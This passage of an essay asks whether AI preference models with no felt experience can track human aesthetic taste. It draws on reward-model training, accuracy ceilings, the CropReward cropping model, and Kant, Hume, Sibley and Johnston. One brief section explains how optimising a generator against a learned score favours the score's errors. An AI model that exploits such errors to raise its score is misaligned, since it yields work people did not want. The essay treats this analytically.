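# Can a system with no felt experience reliably track human aesthetic values?

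## What it means to track aesthetic values, and how a model is trained to do it

People judge pictures, songs, faces and stories partly by how these make them feel. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed measuring a work's aesthetic value by dividing its order by its complexity. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that since 2012, when a large collection of photographs with human ratings appeared, researchers have mostly trained models on people's responses instead. Developers now use such models to choose and generate images, though nobody has shown that the models feel anything. This raises the question of whether following human taste requires feeling.

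For *CropReward*, Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) had twenty graduate students who specialise in image aesthetics compare pairs of versions of the same photograph, such as the original and a tighter crop. The students could also answer "equivalent". Their 106,995 comparisons, covering 1,019 photographs, were used to train a model, also called CropReward, that takes a photograph and a crop and outputs one number. A positive number predicts that people will prefer the crop, and a negative one that they will prefer the original. A student who prefers the crop may feel that the picture is calmer without a distracting edge. The model can make the same choice by computing a score for each version, and there is no good reason to think that it feels anything. Yet on photographs held back from training, its predictions matched the students' judgements 76% of the time for general scenes and 78% for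 portraits. Not every scoring program matches human preferences this reliably. VILA, an older model that rates images one at a time, gave its top rank to a crop that the students liked less than the uncropped photograph.

### Feeling, preference, judgement and value

Philosophers call felt experience phenomenal consciousness. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) defines it with examples. The sting of a pinched hand and a silently hummed tune have it, but the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina does not.

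A functional state is defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states, regardless of what it feels like, if anything. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a pain or a desire depends "solely on its function". Delight in a picture can be described in this way, since certain pictures cause it and it makes people look longer, come back and tell friends. A machine could in principle have a state with the same role, and whether that state felt like anything would be a separate question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, which is roughly the availability of information for report and control, and allows that AI systems may already have some access consciousness.

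People easily run together aesthetic preference, aesthetic judgement and aesthetic value. A preference is liking or choosing one item over another, and it commits a person to nothing beyond their own liking. Someone who enjoys Canary wine, in Kant's example, has no quarrel with someone who does not. A judgement claims more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) follows Kant in giving the judgement of taste two defining features: it rests on felt pleasure or displeasure, and it claims to be correct, so that anyone who judges the opposite is mistaken. Writing the felt basis into the definition would settle by fiat whether an unfeeling system can judge. In a neutral sense, then, an aesthetic judgement is a verdict on a work's aesthetic merit that claims to be correct, whether or not a feeling lies behind it. (Some philosophers hold that a proper verdict must also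 rest on one's own experience of the work, a claim known as the acquaintance principle.)

Aesthetic value is the merit that an aesthetic judgement is about. A person can prefer a pop song from their adolescence to a Bach fugue yet judge the fugue better, and that judgement can be wrong. In Kant's view, even the majority can be wrong about beauty, whereas seasoning is right if it pleases most people.

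Philosophers disagree about what aesthetic merit consists in. The dominant view, according to van der Berg's *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, is hedonism, which holds that a work's aesthetic value is its power to please in a certain way. Hedonists differ on whose pleasure counts. The most relativist let each person set their own standard at each moment. Many more appeal to Hume's idealised "true judges", and Mohan Matthen ties the standard to the culture whose artistic practices the work belongs to. If everyone sets their own standard, a model that predicted each person's responses would capture all the aesthetic value there is. But any sample of actual raters could be wrong if ideal judges set the standard. Hedonists also disagree about whether pleasure is a felt quality. Some count any experience that people value for its own sake as pleasure, partly because works like *Guernica* are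 good but painful to experience.

"Human aesthetic values", in the plural, are the pattern of what people actually find beautiful, moving or well made. A system tracks them if its verdicts vary as human verdicts do, including on new works. It can do this without caring about the works, just as a barometer can track storms without feeling anything.

What a model can track also depends on what researchers ask the raters. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had professional designers compare pairs of AI-generated designs and click "I prefer left" or "I prefer right". *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) asked experts which of two items was better crafted, more coherent or better suited to its brief, and told them to disregard virality and follower counts. The designers' clicks are closer to preferences, while the experts' answers are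 closer to judgements. If majorities can be wrong about aesthetic value, neither kind of answer measures it directly.

### From choices to a score

A preference model, or reward model, scores how much people would prefer an item. Developers often train such models on paired comparisons because people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that aesthetic annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were ones or fives ranged from 10% to 81%. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave ratings.

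The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write r_A for the score of item A and r_B for the score of item B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that A will win with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as an absolute measure of worth. To give scores a reference point, Sheng and colleagues fixed the uncropped photograph at zero, so a positive CropReward score means "better than the original".

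Training uses records of which of two images a person chose for a given prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version for image generators, in which the penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.4, the penalty is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. The procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. A choice of A pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.31, the probability the model gave to B, and a choice of B pulls them together with a force of 0.69. If 69 people in a hundred choose A, these adjustments cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the scores stay where they are. The gap between two scores therefore comes to encode how people divide between the two items,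 but the calculation doesn't include their reasons.

For CropReward, each photograph came with 15 candidates, the original and 14 crops, which makes 105 pairs. As an extra step before training, Sheng and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results for those pairs, using a variant of the formula that allows for ties. They then trained the network to reproduce the differences between the fitted scores.

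*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's four strong assumptions: preferences never form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and it makes no difference who is choosing. Real preferences often break these assumptions. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in any single designer's choices, but the majority vote of five designers formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

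Developers could drop the single score and let a model learn every pair separately, but this can make the model less accurate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same budget of annotations. When a single score does describe the preferences, the upper bound on error is larger for the pair-by-pair model by a factor of order √K, where K is the number of items, because a score pools evidence from every comparison an item appears in. For fifteen crops, √K is a little under four.

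Developers use a trained score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a generator produces several images for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training changes the generator so that its outputs score higher on average, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Sheng and colleagues used their score, CropReward, in both ways. They ran existing cropping methods over 517,889 unlabelled photographs, kept the highest-scoring crop of each, dropped the 40% of photographs whose best crops scored lowest, and trained a new cropping model on the other 310,735. They then applied reinforcement learning against the same score, without a person judging any of the crops.

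### Chance and the ceiling

Widely used image preference models can appear inaccurate. On a standard set of human choices between generated images, Su and colleagues report 61.6% accuracy for PickScore, 65.1% for ImageReward and 66.8% for HPSv3. These figures mean little unless we know how accurate random guessing would be and the highest accuracy a model could reach.

The baseline for choosing between two items is 50%, because a random choice matches the human one half the time, however lopsided human taste may be. Always picking the left-hand item scores 50% only if the experimenters have shuffled the sides, which Wu and colleagues had not done in their pilot. Experts preferred the item in slot A in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so always choosing A scored 0.956 without examining the items, and a rule based on the filenames scored 0.912. The baseline also changes when ties count as a third answer,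 as they do in the cropping data, so CropReward's 76% and HPSv3's 66.8% are not directly comparable.

Disagreement among people sets a ceiling on how accurately a model can predict their preferences. If 70 out of 100 people prefer A, the best possible predictor picks A and is wrong about the other 30. A model with better taste than its raters would not score higher for it, because the test counts every disagreement with them as an error. *UrbanAlign* (2026) estimates the ceiling by splitting the people who voted on the same pair of street scenes into two random halves and comparing their majorities. The halves agreed on which scene was more beautiful 82.9% of the time, and the model under test reached 70.0%.

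Designers disagree more. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, the five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. On average, a designer sides with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, which they take as the ceiling for a model that imitates a single rater. A model that guessed on the three-to-two splits and predicted the majority correctly on every other pair would reach 76.7%. The small network they trained on the designers' rankings reached 61.1%, which looks well short of both figures.

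The 74.1% overstates the designers' agreement, though, because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Comparing each designer with the other four instead, and counting a two-two split as half a match, gives about 60% from the same vote shares. By that measure, the network agreed with the panel roughly as often as one more designer would have. A ceiling estimated from a small panel can be quite inaccurate.

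### Four grades of success

"Reliably tracking human taste" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

1. Predicting the average rating of a population.
2. Predicting a particular person, or trained experts.
3. Staying accurate on new styles, and when something is optimised against the model's score.
4. Valuing the work oneself.

At grade 1, reliability means coming close to the ceiling on works outside the model's training data, for the same population and the same kind of work. Averaging over many raters cancels much of their individual variation and leaves a steadier target. The explainable variance is the part of the variation in ratings that is consistent enough across raters for any model to predict. Averaging also discards information. As Luo and colleagues point out, an average can come from general agreement or from a public split between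 people who love the work and people who hate it, and a model that predicts the average correctly may not distinguish between the two.

Grade 2 requires predicting the judgments of admirers and haters separately. One approach, which *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) adopts, is to fit a Bradley-Terry model for each user. A reliable model predicts a person's judgments better than the population average does, up to the limit set by how consistent that person is from one day to the next. For experts, the test is whether the model matches their judgments when they disagree with most people. Success at grade 1 does not guarantee this. HPSv2.1 was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images, but it matched the designers' majority only 54.3% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and an extra designer matches the majority about 60% of the time, so the model picks up some of the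 designers' preferences, but not much.

Grade 3 requires more than average accuracy. Suppose a model's score equals an image's real appeal plus some error, and a developer generates a thousand images and keeps the one with the highest score. That image will tend to have a large positive error. A harder search strengthens this tendency, and reinforcement learning is a harder search still. The model therefore has to be accurate for the images it scores highest, where its training data may include few human choices or none. New styles pose a similar problem even without such a search. CropReward picked the preferred crop in 82% of pairs from a separate collection, which is encouraging, but those were still crops of photographs, and a painting in an unfamiliar style would be a much harder test.

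Grade 4 concerns the system's own relation to the work. To value something is to treat it as mattering, which means being disposed to seek it, protect it, attend to it and respond emotionally to it. To value it reliably is to keep those dispositions when circumstances change, for instance when no one rewards the right answer. Whether feeling is part of valuing is disputed, and accuracy figures can't settle the dispute. Grade 4 does not build on the other grades. An eccentric collector may love work that almost everyone else dislikes and be very bad at predicting other people's taste. CropReward predicts a fair amount of people's taste but gives no sign of caring how any photograph turns out.

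### Whether present systems feel anything

Nobody knows whether any current AI system has felt experience. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, October 2026) argues from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for it. In *Unconscious by default* (December 2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming calls it dubious to say either that AI is of course not conscious or that it probably already is. Schwitzgebel expects us to remain uncertain even after there are systems whose consciousness people seriously dispute. In a survey of AI scientists reported in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the median respondent put the chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

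The question about taste is therefore what follows for these systems' grasp of human aesthetic values if they have no felt experience. That condition matters when reading the evidence, because a model that tracked taste superbly would show that feeling is unnecessary only if the model lacked it. Whether the largest language models lack feeling is debatable. It is much less debatable for the smallest network that Sheng and colleagues retrained on their students' choices, an older crop-scoring model with about three million parameters. Hardly anyone in the dispute over machine consciousness has such a model in mind. It matched the students' verdicts about 71% of the time, five to seven percentage points behind CropReward, which has about 4.6 billion parameters.

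## The view that aesthetic judgement requires feeling

According to the view that aesthetic judgement requires feeling, a system without felt experience can't judge a picture or a poem, however well it predicts what people will choose. The best arguments for this view predate computers and come from philosophers who asked why people can't settle a question of beauty by proof or by a vote.

### Kant on votes and rules

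The classic source for this view is Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). In its opening part, the *Analytic of the Beautiful*, Kant distinguishes grasping a building's regular structure from being aware of the building with pleasure. Someone who has only grasped the structure has not yet judged the building's beauty. The pleasure reflects how the building affects the person rather than any property of the building, but the person still expects everyone else to share it.

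This kind of pleasure is different from wanting. A person asked whether a palace is beautiful might answer that it wasted the labour of the poor, or that on a desert island they would not bother to wish for one if they had a comfortable hut. Kant accepts both answers but says they don't address the question, which is whether the mere sight of the palace pleases the person, however little they care that it exists. Judging is therefore separate from valuing in his account. Someone can judge the palace beautiful with no disposition to protect it, and a machine that protected beautiful palaces without feeling anything would have made no judgement of taste.

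Kant then rules out two substitutes for the judge's own pleasure. The first is other people's agreement. If someone does not find a poem beautiful, "a hundred voices all lauding it to the skies" will not change their inmost conviction. Many matching reports from other people are good evidence on factual matters. When others disagree with us about beauty, we may suspect that we have seen too few works of the kind, but their disagreement can't convince us that we are wrong. Kant explicitly denies that the judgement rests on a collection of votes, which is what developers use to train preference models.

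Kant also denies that rules can substitute for feeling. A cook may tell a diner that he likes every ingredient in a dish, but the diner still has to taste it. If a poem satisfies every rule of the famous critics but fails to please a reader, Kant would sooner conclude that the rules are wrong. Even a true generalisation does not count as a judgement of taste. "All tulips are beautiful" is for Kant a logical judgement, reached by comparing many cases, whereas a judgement of taste concerns a particular tulip and the pleasure it gives. A score from CropReward, the photograph-cropping model, is a logical judgement by this standard, because the model applies to a new crop a regularity it learned from past ones.

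A Kantian could draw two arguments about AI from these passages. The first is that a preference model lacks independence, because it takes its whole standard from its raters, and Kant calls it heteronomy to let other people's verdicts determine one's own. Kant accepts learning from others. He thinks taste needs examples more than any other faculty does, and his young poet, who at first defends a bad poem against everyone, rightly changes his mind once practice has sharpened his judgement. But Kant rejects imitation, and a model trained only to match choices does imitate. This argument is not really about feeling, however, since a person with strong feelings may still defer to every critic, and a machine might develop its own standards while feeling nothing.

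The other argument concerns what kind of being can judge beauty. Kant holds that the agreeable exists even for animals without reason, and the good for every rational being, but beauty only for beings that are both rational and animal. This excludes pure spirits, and it would also exclude a machine that could reason but had no feelings. The argument's strength depends on why the pleasure has to be felt. Kant traces the pleasure to a free play in which imagination and understanding enliven each other. This is largely a description of what the two faculties do, so a machine might have a functional counterpart. Kant adds that the judgement rests on a sensation of this activity, but he gives no argument that an unfelt signal of it could not serve, since he was not considering such a case. His account excludes unfeeling judges because of how it defines judging, and someone who defines judging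 without requiring feeling can accept much of the rest.

He also doesn't deny that taste follows patterns. He writes that criticism, practised as an art, looks to the empirical, psychological rules by which taste actually proceeds. Applying those rules can't replace judging for oneself, but a system needs only the rules to predict people's judgements.

### The key in the wine cask

Hume also starts from feeling. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he says that beauty belongs "entirely to the sentiment" and is not a quality in objects. Yet he thinks that anyone who ranks the minor poet Ogilby with Milton is as wrong as someone who thinks a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He reconciles these claims by arguing that objects have qualities naturally fitted to produce certain feelings, and that some people respond to those qualities even when they are too faint or too mixed together for others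 to notice.

He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

A chemical test could have done part of what the kinsmen did, because the iron was in the wine whatever anyone felt about it. A thorough chemist might even have done better, since each kinsman missed what the other tasted. But the kinsmen also judged that the wine was good and that the taint made it worse. Finding the key confirmed only that the wine was tainted. For drinkers who enjoyed a hint of iron, the same key would explain why the wine was so good. The kinsmen's verdict came from liking and disliking, and no analysis of the wine alone could supply it.

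Hume's account of artistic rules, however, suggests how someone could calibrate a system without feeling on people's responses. He describes the rules as "general observations" about what has pleased people in different countries and ages. He also describes testing a work's beauty as an experiment that needs a calm mind, close attention and a suitable time and place, just as judging flavours needs a person without a fever. A researcher who gathered the responses of good judges in good conditions and fitted a model to them would be following Hume's method with better records. The method requires feeling in the people whose responses it uses, but not in whoever applies the resulting rules.

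The result depends heavily on whose responses the model learns from. If the researcher had polled the people who laughed at the kinsmen, the model would have learned that the kinsmen were wrong. Hume's standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who combine good sense and delicate feeling with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. A system without feeling can't be a true judge, because delicate feeling is one of the requirements. It might still be able to identify true judges, since Hume says that who they are is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". Even true judges would not always agree. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard can rank such preferences.

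The wine story is also an easier case for Hume than most in the arts, because no physical evidence like the key can settle a dispute about a poem. In place of the key, Hume uses a general principle of art. To persuade a bad critic, he would state the principle, illustrate it with works whose effect the critic already admits, and then show that it covers the disputed case. This works only if the critic has felt the effect of the examples. In poetry, people therefore check one feeling largely against others, so poetry supports the feeling view more than the wine story does.

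### Why no description guarantees grace

*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) makes a modern counterpart to Kant's claim about rules. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting uses pale blues and has kneeling figures, but seeing that it is serene or lacks balance takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than a matter of liking. He accepts that a vase is delicate because of its colour and curves, but denies that any set of such features guarantees that it is delicate.

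Sibley compares "delicate" with "intelligent". There is no fixed list of conditions for intelligence either, but skill at chess can only count in its favour, and after enough such facts nobody can deny that a person is intelligent. Paleness, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but they are equally typical of insipid and washed-out ones, so a vase that fits the description perfectly may turn out to be merely insipid when we look at it. The same colour that makes one picture succeed can spoil another. Sibley allows that descriptions can rule out some terms, since a painting that consists of a few pale bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. He also allows rare cases where a description is enough to apply a term, such as calling a badly ravaged face ugly.

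Then he imagines a man with no aesthetic sensitivity who hides the lack by working out generalisations. The man often says the right thing through induction and shrewd guessing, though "he has not seen, but guessed" that the object is delicate. A slight change in the object might ruin his calculations at any moment.

Sibley's description of this man is remarkably close to a description of a preference model. Sibley makes a philosophical point, that no set of non-aesthetic facts puts delicacy beyond question, and a forecast, that the man "might as easily have been wrong as right". The philosophical point can be true even if the facts make delicacy very probable, and a model only has to be right often. Sibley insists that complexity is not the obstacle, because even a huge stock of samples would supply no conditions, meaning features that would settle the matter. But a system trained on samples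 does not need such conditions. The forecast conflicts with Sibley's own supposition that the man is frequently right. It can also be tested. CropReward faced pairs that differed only in their framing, the kind of small change that was supposed to defeat the guesser, and it still usually matched the students' choices. This is only a partial test, because preferring a crop is not the same as recognising delicacy. Experiments on taste that people can't put into words go further.

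Sibley's case also supports the feeling view only with the added premise that discerning aesthetic qualities is itself a felt experience. The man in the case lacks the ability to discern these qualities, an ability Sibley compares to seeing that a book is red. Sibley does not argue that this ability requires pleasure, or that an unfeeling system could never acquire it.

The acquaintance principle is a related requirement. The philosopher Richard Wollheim wrote in 1980, as quoted by Hopkins, that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can pass them to another only "within very narrow limits". Taken literally, this is too strict, because a good photograph of a building can support a judgement of the building. Conceptual art is another difficulty, because seeing the object may add little to knowing the idea. Sauchelli argues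 in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* that such works do not refute a properly qualified version of the principle.

Whether a machine can satisfy the principle depends on what "experience" means. An image model processes the picture it scores, so it has more contact with the work than someone who has only read a review. If that contact counts as experience, the model satisfies the principle. If experience has to be felt, the model fails, but then the principle already assumes that aesthetic judgement requires feeling and can't be evidence for that view.

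### What feeling discloses

Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, connects feeling with perception by arguing that affect, which includes states such as attraction, revulsion and delight, can be a way of finding out about things. He is interested in very specific values, such as the particular way in which one person is charming. He argues that people need to have been moved by such values to know them, just as they need to sense cherry red to know much about its nature. Someone without the right affect is "aspect-blind", and the world looks more neutral to them than it is. The affect need not be intense, since a cool appraisal is sometimes the fitting response.

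The rival position, projectivism, holds that the world contains no such values and that we project our feelings onto it. Against this, Johnston asks us to imagine someone with an urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, who has no interest in opening the doors and doesn't enjoy the knobs. This person would be baffled by their own behaviour, however strong the urge. A chess addict who wishes he could stop is not baffled, because he can see the appeal of chess. Johnston explains that the addict's feeling presents something good in chess, while the urge presents nothing. He thinks this difference would disappear if feelings were only psychological forces.

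Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that Johnston has not shown that his rivals can't explain the same facts. Those rivals include projectivists and dispositionalists such as David Lewis, who identify a thing's value with its tendency to produce certain responses. Wedgwood adds that an affective state might disclose a value without being a literal sensing of it. This weakens Johnston's comparison with colour but leaves feeling an important role in how people come to know what is valuable.

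Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, connect feeling with caring rather than with knowledge. Their main example is Warren Quinn's radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want music or news, and he doesn't enjoy turning radios on. Smithies and Weiss argue that he has no reason to do it, because no amount of reflection would show him anything to be said for it. They think a felt attraction would give him a reason, and that desires give reasons only because they are dispositions to have such feelings. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies analyses desire itself as a disposition to feel pleasure when one imagines the thing desired.

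If Smithies and Weiss are right, an unfeeling system that sought out and protected good pictures would be in radioman's position. Sibley similarly said that his insensitive man would have no more reason to choose tasteful objects than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. But Smithies and Weiss accept that an "affective zombie", a creature with no felt affect, could have states that motivate it exactly as our feelings motivate us. Their argument does not imply that the creature would choose worse pictures.

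Radioman is also weak support for a conclusion about valuing, because he lacks more than feelings about radios. He has no curiosity about what is on, no disappointment when a set is broken, and no link between radios and the rest of his plans, all of which normally accompany caring. The intuition that he has no reasons would be weaker for a system that had all of these in functional form. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, likewise doubts that the feel of affective experiences explains why they give reasons, and looks to their function instead.

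### The argument in six premises

Put together, these arguments yield a case against unfeeling systems that no one of the philosophers states in full.

1. To judge a work aesthetically is to base a verdict on one's own response to it. Other people's verdicts and general rules can't take its place.
2. The response in question is a feeling.
3. Only a feeling discloses the specific way in which a work is beautiful, moving or graceful.
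4. Nobody understands a work's aesthetic value without such a disclosure.
5. Nobody can reliably match human aesthetic verdicts, including verdicts on new works, without understanding the works' aesthetic value.
6. The system feels nothing.

Three conclusions follow, from different premises:

- The system cannot judge (from 1, 2 and 6).
- The system cannot understand (from 3, 4 and 6).
- The system cannot track (from 3, 4, 5 and 6).

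The premises about judging come mainly from Kant and partly from Wollheim, and the claim about disclosure comes from Johnston. Only Sibley's forecast supports the claim that matching people's verdicts requires understanding, so a critic can reject the conclusion about tracking and keep the other two conclusions.

### Whether an unfeeling system can judge

Most of the debate has been about testimony, or whether we may adopt an aesthetic opinion just because someone tells us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls those who say no pessimists and those who say yes optimists. Pessimists argue that it seems odd to form a confident opinion that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made on the word of a film magazine's editor alone. It also seems wrong to announce that *Guernica* is harrowing without having seen it, though we can say on hearsay that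 Lisbon is the capital of Portugal.

Optimists have several replies. Jon Robson suggests that people form aesthetic beliefs from testimony more often than they realise, and that the *Guernica* remark sounds wrong because it misleadingly implies first-hand experience. But adding "but I haven't seen it" should then remove the false implication, and instead it makes the remark sound worse. Aaron Meskin argues that we are right to be wary of aesthetic testimony because the people who give it are often unreliable, being snobbish or badly informed. The pessimist's intuition is also weaker in some cases. Few people object when someone accepts on testimony that a lost painting was beautiful, or that a distant valley is. People also spend time and money on films because critics praised them, which would be strange if the praise gave them almost no information.

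The premise that a judge must rely on their own response is very plausible if a judgement is a state of appreciation, in which one experiences a work's qualities as worth having, and doubtful if it is a belief. Testimony can't produce appreciation, and optimists don't deny this. But Robson argues that it is hard to see why testimony couldn't support an aesthetic belief when it supports nearly every other belief.

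Some pessimists accept that testimony can yield aesthetic knowledge but hold that a further norm forbids us to use it. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen suggests why people would keep such a norm by comparing appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but often the point is to play. Similarly, appreciators try to reach correct judgements, but the point is the looking, interpreting and arguing involved. On this view, taking a verdict from an expert is like looking up the answer to a puzzle. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen presents the norm as one we impose on ourselves to protect a small domain where people still perceive particular things for their own sake.

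A preference model can be compared with two of Nguyen's characters. Inductive Kate forms thoughtful reactions to every film she sees, but then declares that a Tarantino film she has not seen is clever and perverse because his earlier ones were. Audio Tour Brandon looks at the paintings covered by a museum's audio tour, notices the details it mentions, and accepts its verdict on each painting once he sees the qualities for himself. Nguyen would trust Brandon's opinions but not Kate's opinion of the unseen film, even though he thinks Kate's aesthetic life is going well and Brandon's is impoverished. Like Brandon, a preference model examines the work and takes its standards from others, but unlike the model, Brandon sees the qualities for himself. If Nguyen is right, Brandon's impoverished aesthetic life is no reason to doubt his verdicts, and the same could be true of the model.

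Nguyen's account is disputable, since hearing a verdict need not end the activity he values; people who hear one often go and look for themselves. But if even part of the demand for first-hand judgement comes from what people want out of art, that part does not apply to a system built to sort photographs. A person who lets a machine choose all their pictures may be missing the point of having them, but that does not mean the machine has misjudged the pictures.

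Whether CropReward makes a judgement at all is a separate question. The Stanford entry cites Simon Blackburn's observation that some apparent aesthetic claims are really reports of a consensus. Someone who says that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman of the ancient world is probably passing on her reputation. A preference score is likewise most naturally read as an estimate of what the raters would choose. Pessimists can accept such estimates, because they never denied that we can learn from others what others like. So CropReward probably does not judge photographs, but this is because it estimates popularity rather than merit, not because it lacks feeling. The case for calling it judgement would be stronger with a more capable system that weighed a work's merits, criticised its own first impression and sometimes overruled the majority. Kant would still deny that such a system was judging,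 but if judgement is belief, the arguments about testimony give no reason to agree with him.

### Whether it can understand

Some pessimists argue that nobody understands the claim "this is beautiful" without experiencing the particular beauty it refers to. According to the Stanford entry, Malcolm Budd replies that a general grasp of beauty is enough. I may need some experience of green to understand that a car is green, but I do not need to have seen its exact shade.

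The answer works well for a person who has enjoyed many paintings and hears about another. It is much weaker for a system that has never enjoyed anything, because the comparison with green does not rule out that some experience of the general quality is necessary. Most defences of aesthetic testimony have this limit when applied to machines. They show that a being with feelings need not feel something each time it makes an aesthetic judgement, but they do not address systems with no feelings at all.

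In *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, Livingston (2003) argues that adequate aesthetic judgements may sometimes rest on a description of a work or on a substitute for it. But even a perfect description can't give us a chance to gauge how valuable the work is to experience, and it can sometimes spoil that chance. An unfeeling system could hold every true belief about a symphony and still be unable to gauge the value of experiencing it. It would have to rely on people who had had the experience to tell it that value.

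Aesthetic understanding can also mean grasping the reasons why a work has a certain value, which is how Alison Hills defines it, according to the Stanford entry. The case against machines is weaker on this definition. Sibley says that we could tell his insensitive man that something was delicate, give a bogus explanation, and never be found out. This amounts to a test, and a system would pass it if it caught the bogus explanations and could say which change to a drawing would destroy its grace. It would be odd to deny that such a system understood anything about grace, even if it had never felt the appeal of a graceful line.

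Detailed praise from a language model is poor evidence of admiration, because language models can produce specific praise of almost anything on request. Johnston observes that specific praise is a reliable sign that the admirer is taken with the person admired, because otherwise they would not have noticed so much. That inference is sensible for letters of recommendation that people write for each other.

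If Johnston is right that feeling discloses specific values, a system without feeling lacks the understanding that comes from acquaintance with them, and no number of ratings will provide it. The system may still be able to know which works have those values and which features of the works give rise to them.

### Whether it can track

The conclusion about tracking depends on the premise that matching people's verdicts requires understanding, and several of the philosophers on whom the feeling view relies supply counterexamples. Johnston describes a person who suddenly acquires "imageless clairvoyance", in which convictions about what is happening in the next room arrive with no accompanying experience. These convictions would at first need justification, and Johnston says that only a record of success could provide it. He uses the case to show what experience adds to belief, but it also shows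 that convictions can be accurate without experience. Developers are in much the same position with a preference model. The score doesn't explain why a picture appeals, and they come to trust it by checking it against people's choices.

In another of his examples, a lecturer is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time when, midway through the course, his feeling for the subject collapses. He hears his own words as if they were a stranger's, yet the lecture remains professional and the students enjoy it. His competence outlasts the feeling, at least for a while. A defender of the feeling view can fairly reply that he acquired the competence when he still cared. A trained model has a similar but less direct history, because the people who supplied its data had the feelings.

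The argument about tracking still shows that the system depends on people who feel. Sibley remarks that if everyone were like his insensitive man, nobody would have any use for a concept like delicacy. There would also be no choices on which to train a model of human taste. Feeling is therefore needed somewhere, but these arguments do not show that it is needed when the system gives its verdict.

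The lack of feeling could still make a difference with new kinds of work. Hume says that if the supposed faults in Ariosto's poetry turned out to please, they could not be faults, however "unexpected and unaccountable" the pleasure, and critics would have to change their rules. A reader of a poem that pleases despite breaking the rules can feel the pleasure at once and take it as a sign that others will too. A model has only the regularities in earlier responses, and when those stop holding, it needs new responses from people before it can correct itself. How often this happens, and how much it reduces accuracy, are empirical questions.

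## Two views on which tracking does not require feeling

The feeling view's case against accurate unfeeling systems depends on the premise that matching people's aesthetic verdicts requires a kind of understanding of the works that is impossible without feeling. This premise is false on two other views, for different reasons. On the functional view, to value a work is to be in a state that plays a certain role in thought and action, so a system that felt nothing could both track human taste and value the works it judged. On the learned-prediction view, the system values nothing but can still infer taste from the responses of people who have feelings. A gallery that only wanted good predictions could ignore the difference between these views, but it would matter to someone who hoped the system would look after the pictures when nobody was checking its answers.

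### Valuing as a role

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a detailed account of valuing in an essay called "Valuing" (2010). Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates its four conditions with someone who values going to the opera for its own sake:

1. She believes that going to the opera is good or worthwhile.
2. She is prone to emotions about it that depend on the circumstances, such as ecstasy at the finale of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance.
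3. She is disposed to experience these emotions as appropriate. She isn't embarrassed, for example, that the third act made her sad.
4. She tends to treat facts about opera as reasons for doing things, such as keeping an evening free.

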